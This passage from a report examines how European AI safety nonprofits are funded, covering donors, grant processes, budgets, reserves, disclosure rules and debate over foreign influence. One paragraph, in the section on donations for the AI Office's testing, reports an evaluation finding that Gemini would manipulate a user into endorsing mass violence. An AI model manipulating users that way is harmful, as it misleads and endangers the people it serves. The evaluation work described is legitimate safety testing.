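SaferAI also received a grant through Manifund, an American funding platform. SaferAI has other institutional and private funders from the AI safety field, but said it could not name them all publicly "for various reasons".

The Centre for Future Generations names its donors but not the amounts they gave. According to its *Funding principles*, its seed money came from the Tanka Foundation and the Dreamery Foundation, through which co-founder Steven Schuurman gives to causes in Europe. This money covers the Centre's baseline costs for its first five years. In October 2025, the Centre also listed seven donors to particular programmes. At least four are American: the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, DAFgiving360, Giving What We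 Can USA and ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander.

Some of this money is unrelated to AI. The DAFgiving360 donation came from a climate fund, and Giving Green's *Centre for Future Generations* (2025) describes a grant for the Centre's work on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Even a full list of amounts would therefore overstate what American donors spent on the Centre's AI team, unless the Centre also broke them down by programme.

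When CeSIA asked for more funding on Manifund in 2024, it had already raised $150,000 but did not say from whom. It is also unclear who pays for Arq and Pour Demain. The Centre for Future Generations said Arq would be financially independent but did not name a donor.

Coefficient Giving, the American funder known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is much larger than any of these donors. It has given away more than $4 billion since 2014, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). Its known grants in this field went to neighbouring organisations rather than the groups themselves. Open Philanthropy's grants list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $2,995,207 for GovAI in February 2025 and $5,423,018 for an AI governance programme at Oxford. Coefficient Giving may also support some of the groups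 in Paris and Brussels. It could be one of SaferAI's undisclosed funders, but that is a guess.

| Recipient | Donor | American? | Amount and date | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Jaan Tallinn, advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund | No, Estonian | $311,000 recommended, 2025 | Unknown |
| SaferAI | Adam Gleave's grant budget on Manifund | American platform, original donor unknown | Most of about $125,000, early 2025 | Unknown |
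| SaferAI | Other funders | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| CeSIA | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | $150,000, 2024 | 44% of the planned first-year budget |
| Centre for Future Generations | Dreamery and Tanka foundations | Dreamery no, Tanka unclear | Undisclosed, first five years | Undisclosed |
| Centre for Future Generations | ACX Grants | Yes | $30,000, 2025 | Equal to about 0.5% of 2025 income |
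| Centre for Future Generations | Silicon Valley Community Foundation, DAFgiving360, Giving What We Can USA | Yes | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Arq | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pour Demain | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| The Future Society | Jaan Tallinn | No, Estonian | $336,000 recommended, 2025 | Unknown |
| AI Standards Lab and partner | Jaan Tallinn | No, Estonian | $328,000 recommended, 2025 | Unknown |
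| Talos Network | Future of Life Institute | Yes | $129,000, July 2026 | Unknown |

These figures neither support nor refute the claim that the European groups need American money to survive. For the five smaller groups, the American amount is known for only one grant, which is very small.

### How SaferAI obtained its grants

Manifund gives people it calls regrantors a budget to hand out as they see fit. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, everything on the platform is public and a grant can take only days. A group describes its plans on a web page, and a regrantor reads them, asks questions and, if convinced, commits money and explains why.

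SaferAI said on its page that it would use its next $300,000 to pay Campos, who drew no salary as director, add part-time staff and research assistants, and hire machine learning researchers to develop risk models with Malcolm Murray. Based on the opportunities they saw, its leaders estimated that they could use €2 million or more in total. A donor would still have to judge whether a young organisation could spend that much well.

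Adam Gleave wrote that he would in principle be excited to give SaferAI at least the whole $300,000. He had only about $125,000 left, so he gave most of that, around a quarter of his total Manifund budget. He had not searched the field thoroughly and did not claim that SaferAI was the best use of the money. He declared no significant relationship with the team beyond chatting with Campos at conferences about twice a year.

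One person could therefore decide quickly, and anyone can read his reasons. But his budget covered less than half of what SaferAI wanted, so its leaders had to keep looking for funding.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process is more elaborate. In 2025, twelve evaluators estimated how much good each applicant would do with each additional sum. In an invented example, an evaluator values SaferAI's first $100,000 at 10 and its second at 6, and another applicant's at 8 and 7. If the evaluator has $300,000 to give, SaferAI gets $100,000 and the other applicant $200,000. The evaluators discuss and revise their estimates. Tallinn decides how much to trust each evaluator and can adjust the final amounts.

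Of SaferAI's $311,000, $307,000 came from the three evaluators on the "Freedom" track, one of three tracks. The six evaluators on the main track recommended nothing for SaferAI. They may have liked it but left the other evaluators to fund it, since they could see where money was going. But with three different evaluators on the Freedom track, SaferAI might have received very little.

The $311,000 included a $111,000 matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. If he matched outside donations dollar for dollar, SaferAI would need to raise $111,000 to claim all of it. If he gave three dollars for each outside dollar, it would need to raise $37,000. The fund intends such pledges to make groups less dependent on a single donor, but they also mean that a group can't safely base its hiring on the full amount.

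Larger funders often ask applicants for a short expression of interest first. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance projects, *Request for Proposals*, closed on 25 January 2026. It was open to applicants worldwide and offered general support for organisations as well as money for research and training.

General support is particularly useful for technical governance. A project grant can pay for a benchmark, but general support gives a group the security to cover continuing costs, such as a bookkeeper or a standards expert who must attend meetings for years. Good Ventures' *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* reports that in August 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended £4 million over three years for the British think tank's general costs and promised to match up to another £3 million of its fundraising. None of the five smaller groups is known to have a comparable American grant.

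A group that wants more money after a grant ends usually has to make its case again, and it helps to show what it did with the last grant. In a final report on its ACX grant, posted on Manifund and dated 30 July 2026, the Centre for Future Generations listed its scenario updates, its briefings for officials and the AI Preparedness Report, for which the team had tested more than forty policy options. The Centre accounted for all its spending, including €21 for a working lunch, and covered an €18.39 overspend itself.

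### Donations for work the AI Office has ordered

Donors also pay for some of the testing that the AI Office needs. Founders Pledge reports in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that it gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for evaluations of harmful manipulation. The charity is based in London and raises money from entrepreneurs, some of whom may well be American.

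FAR.AI had already tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful views. According to Founders Pledge, Google's Gemini refused a direct request to endorse mass violence but would manipulate a user into endorsing it. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on such topics by more than 50 percentage points. The new grant pays for the evaluations FAR.AI is developing for the AI Office's manipulation consortium, which also includes CeSIA. Apart Research used its grant for a six-month task force meant to produce results before the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

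The two grants total about €609,000, about half the €1.2 million ceiling for the whole contract on manipulation. FAR.AI's grant alone exceeds the consortium's average maximum of €400,000 a year under that ceiling. Either good evaluations cost much more than the AI Office budgeted for, or the two nonprofits are doing more than the AI Office ordered. Founders Pledge explains the grants mainly by timing, saying that the nonprofits needed money before the deadline. It also says that regulators have to rely on outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates.

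This arrangement benefits the Commission, at least in the short term, because it gets more tests sooner without having to pay for them. The Commission had already made manipulation one of its priorities, so the donor did not choose the subject.

A donor who funds work on one risk but not another can still affect which risks the regulator understands best. If FAR.AI's manipulation tests become much better than the tests for cyberattacks, the AI Office may find it easier to act on manipulation, whether or not it is the greater danger. A company facing a fine might also ask who paid for the test. The AI Office could answer more easily if it published a list of its contractors' privately funded work.

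Many of these contractors also share a donor. In 2025, Tallinn's evaluators recommended about $3.3 million for FAR.AI, SecureBio, GovAI, METR and SaferAI combined, nearly $2 million of it as matching pledges. This money was for the organisations in general, not for their European contracts, but it comes to about €2.9 million, close to the €3 million a year that the AI Office planned to spend on its whole technical assistance tender. If Tallinn lost interest in AI, several of the AI Office's suppliers would be short of money at the same time.

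### Hiring when the money arrives

CeSIA's appeal on Manifund shows how closely jobs can depend on grants. CeSIA planned to spend $338,000 over twelve months, including $212,000 on salaries. The $150,000 it had already raised paid for a head of research, a head of policy and half of the executive director's salary. It still needed money for the other half, the heads of operations and strategy, a part-time scientific director and a part-time communications expert.

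Salaries averaged about $35,000 per full-time post, and CeSIA also had more than fifteen volunteers. When another user asked whether it was trying to do too much, Florent Berthet, its head of operations, replied that the technical team would limit itself to a few benchmarks if money or staff ran short. CeSIA's technical work could therefore shrink or grow depending on donors. The appeal may have failed, since one would-be donor complained of a high minimum and a short deadline and had to ask for another way to give.

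An ACX grant paid €25,034.62 to cover 85 percent of one analyst's salary costs at the Centre for Future Generations from January to April 2026. At that rate, the analyst's full salary costs would be about €88,000 a year. The analyst may have had a permanent contract, with other donors paying before and after, but someone at the Centre had to find those donors and match grants to months of work.

A larger organisation can have the same problem on a larger scale. The table shows the accounts of the Centre for Future Generations' Dutch foundation, taken from the filings Centre for Future Generations (2024) and, for 2025, its *Standard form publication requirement*.

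| Year | Income | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €2.66 million | €1.96 million | €0.70 million surplus |
| 2024 | €3.73 million | €4.80 million | €1.07 million deficit |
| 2025 | €5.42 million | €7.12 million | €1.71 million deficit |

The Centre for Future Generations' income doubled between 2023 and 2025, while its spending rose to more than three and a half times its 2023 level. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which gives slightly higher totals than the filing, describes the 2025 deficit as a planned use of reserves to grow before new income was confirmed. By the end of 2025, the continuity reserve had fallen from about €2.8 million to €464,976, enough for roughly 23 days' spending at that year's rate. The reserve fell by more than the year's deficit, and the filing does not explain the difference.

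The Centre had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff across all its subjects in 2025. In July 2026 it said it wanted to stay at its present size while it found more donors. The five-year guarantee from its seed funders may also be ending, and is already over if it began in 2021, at the start of the Centre's first plan, which covered 2021 to 2025.

Money may have played a part in the decision to make Arq independent. The split took at least four people off the Centre's payroll when its reserve was nearly gone. A new foundation could also seek grants from AI donors who did not want to support work on climate or brain implants. The Centre gave different reasons for the split, and there is no direct evidence that money was a factor.

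None of the five groups is publicly known to have dismissed staff because a donor changed its priorities. The nearest documented case is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British research charity that studies AI, which had a much smaller budget in 2023 than in 2022 because of a funding shortfall. Its supporters over the years included Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and many individuals, but having several donors did not protect it. Donors may reduce their funding at the same time if they are influenced by the same arguments and markets.

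### Do foreign donors steer European policy?

Many of these donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and time can do the most good. Its supporters often regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Critics object that a few wealthy foreigners with this view can decide which European experts get paid, and so which arguments officials hear. Officials may then spend more time on speculative catastrophes and less on discrimination or jobs.

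There is no public evidence that a donor told SaferAI or the Centre for Future Generations what to recommend. A donor can still change the debate by choosing whom to fund. If it funds ten applicants and rejects ninety, the ten will be sincere, but they will agree with the donor more often than the ninety would have.

The funding also encourages the groups to take common positions. In 2026 Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that runs coordination groups for about 130 organisations in AI policy and biosecurity. Founders Pledge hopes these organisations will share information, align their strategies and respond together to events such as a new model release. It thinks they previously wasted effort and contradicted one another in public. Some public contradiction is useful, though, to officials who want to know whether experts really agree. It is not known whether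 any of the five groups takes part.

The Centre for Future Generations says that it takes no primary funding from governments or companies and no funding at all from political parties. It also voluntarily discloses that the Dreamery Foundation has supported pro-climate and pro-European parties. However, it describes its funding on one page as "entirely philanthropic", while its list of donors includes ARIA, a British government research agency. Its rule against "primary" funding allows smaller public grants, so the wording on that page is probably the only problem.

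SaferAI answers that it has several funders and may be able to say more in private. This could satisfy an official who asks, but it doesn't help a journalist or a rival group.

Foreign money is also common among established Brussels think tanks. Friends of Europe's *List of Partners in 2025* (2026) shows that Google and China's mission to the EU each gave it between €101,000 and €250,000. The European Policy Centre's *Contributions to projects above 3000 € in 2024* lists the American and British missions to the EU.

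The groups' supporters also point to company lobbying. According to Manifund's page on SaferAI, AI companies are making significant efforts to obstruct safety standards. The largest of these companies have far more money than the nonprofits. If 3 percent of Alphabet's turnover exceeds €9 billion, as Christoph estimated, the company takes in the Centre for Future Generations' 2025 spending in less than 13 minutes. Turnover is not a lobbying budget, but Google's contribution to Friends of Europe, one think tank among many, may have been nearly as large as the biggest known grant to SaferAI.

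This comparison suggests that the nonprofits are unlikely to drown out the companies. It is less reassuring for organisations concerned with discrimination or working conditions, because they compete with SaferAI for the same officials' attention and usually have no technology company backing them either.

The criticism seems strongest where the same few donors support the training programmes, the advocates and the regulator's contractors. The Future of Life Institute, for example, funds the Talos Fellowship, employs advocates in Brussels and is one of the places Talos fellows can work. These arrangements are legal and mostly visible, but an official who receives similar advice from three such groups should check whether they reached it independently.

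### What the groups have to disclose

The European Policy Centre publishes the exact amount of every project contribution above €3,000. The first on its list is €3,114 from the Talos Network. Friends of Europe reports amounts in bands, but it names the "ultimate funder" even when the money comes through an intermediary.

The second rule would be especially useful for AI groups. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages funds for many donors, who recommend where their money should go, so a list that names only the foundation may not show who chose the recipient. Similarly, an American charity officially receives Tallinn's grant for AI Standards Lab, so someone who looked only at the last payment might think the money was American.

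National rules can make more information public. Germany's public lobby register contains the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements*. The Centre for Future Generations publishes yearly accounts as a Dutch public benefit organisation, and these show that its reserve is shrinking. Such accounts show whether a group is in financial trouble, but groups don't have to name their donors in them.

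In December 2023, the European Commission proposed a directive that would require organisations to register and disclose payments if they lobby on behalf of a non-EU government or a body that acts for one. The rules would not cover an ordinary grant from a private American foundation. They would not cover Tallinn's donations either, since he is an EU citizen giving his own money. The directive would therefore reveal little about the donors discussed here.

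The groups could voluntarily disclose more by publishing a yearly list of donors above €10,000, with the amounts and the original sources. This would take a small nonprofit perhaps a day to compile. Some donors might insist on anonymity, and a group with two months' money in the bank will find it hard to refuse them. It could still publish the total it receives from anonymous donors and the share that comes from its largest donor.

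### European donors and public money

The main European alternative is the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations. According to its *Annual report 2025*, the fund had 17 funding partners that year and supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries. Its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* links to newer announcements that 18 partners have pledged €10 million and that the Dutch Postcode Lottery is giving €1 million towards a new five-year strategy.

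These sums are modest compared with Tallinn's 2025 round, which recommended about €30 million, though that round covered the whole world and many subjects. The Fund has partners from outside Europe, so not all of its money is European.

The European AI & Society Fund's grants tend to be smaller than those in the table. The 14 grants in its *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* average just under €130,000, less than half of what Tallinn's evaluators recommended for SaferAI. One recipient, the Spanish group Civio, got €77,000. The Fund also offers grantees €5,000 for training and wellbeing. Twenty-nine asked for it in 2025, and one request in five was about individual wellbeing at work, so strain on staff is not limited to groups with American donors.

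More than half of the organisations the Fund supports work on social or environmental justice, so a proposal to estimate the probability of a biological attack might seem out of place. Work on enforcing the AI Act would fit better, because the Fund already pays CDT Europe to help civil society take part in implementing it. CeSIA and Pour Demain could plausibly apply for funding for similar work.

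Individual Europeans have been at least as important as such funds. Schuurman helped to start the Centre for Future Generations, and Tallinn is SaferAI's largest known donor. Either could do as much damage by withdrawing support as an American foundation could. In London, Founders Pledge raised $10.8 million for its work on global catastrophic risks in 2025, as giving to the programme grew by 277 percent. The programme can help many groups, but they would be unwise to plan several years of salaries around funding that has grown so fast.

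Public money is the other possible source. In the summer of 2025, someone who works in EU procurement support complained in a post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, that AI safety groups were not applying for tenders worth millions. The writer also organised an online event where these groups could find bid partners. The writer had a professional interest in more bids, but the advice was sound, as SaferAI and CeSIA both won work from the €9.08M tender.

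Tenders can't replace grants altogether. The Commission pays for reports and tests it has ordered, and it will not order a campaign for stricter rules or a critical rating of a company it regulates. It also usually won't pay for a year of work on a method that might fail. SaferAI developed its approach to risk modelling before the AI Office bought any of it, so that earlier work needed other funding.
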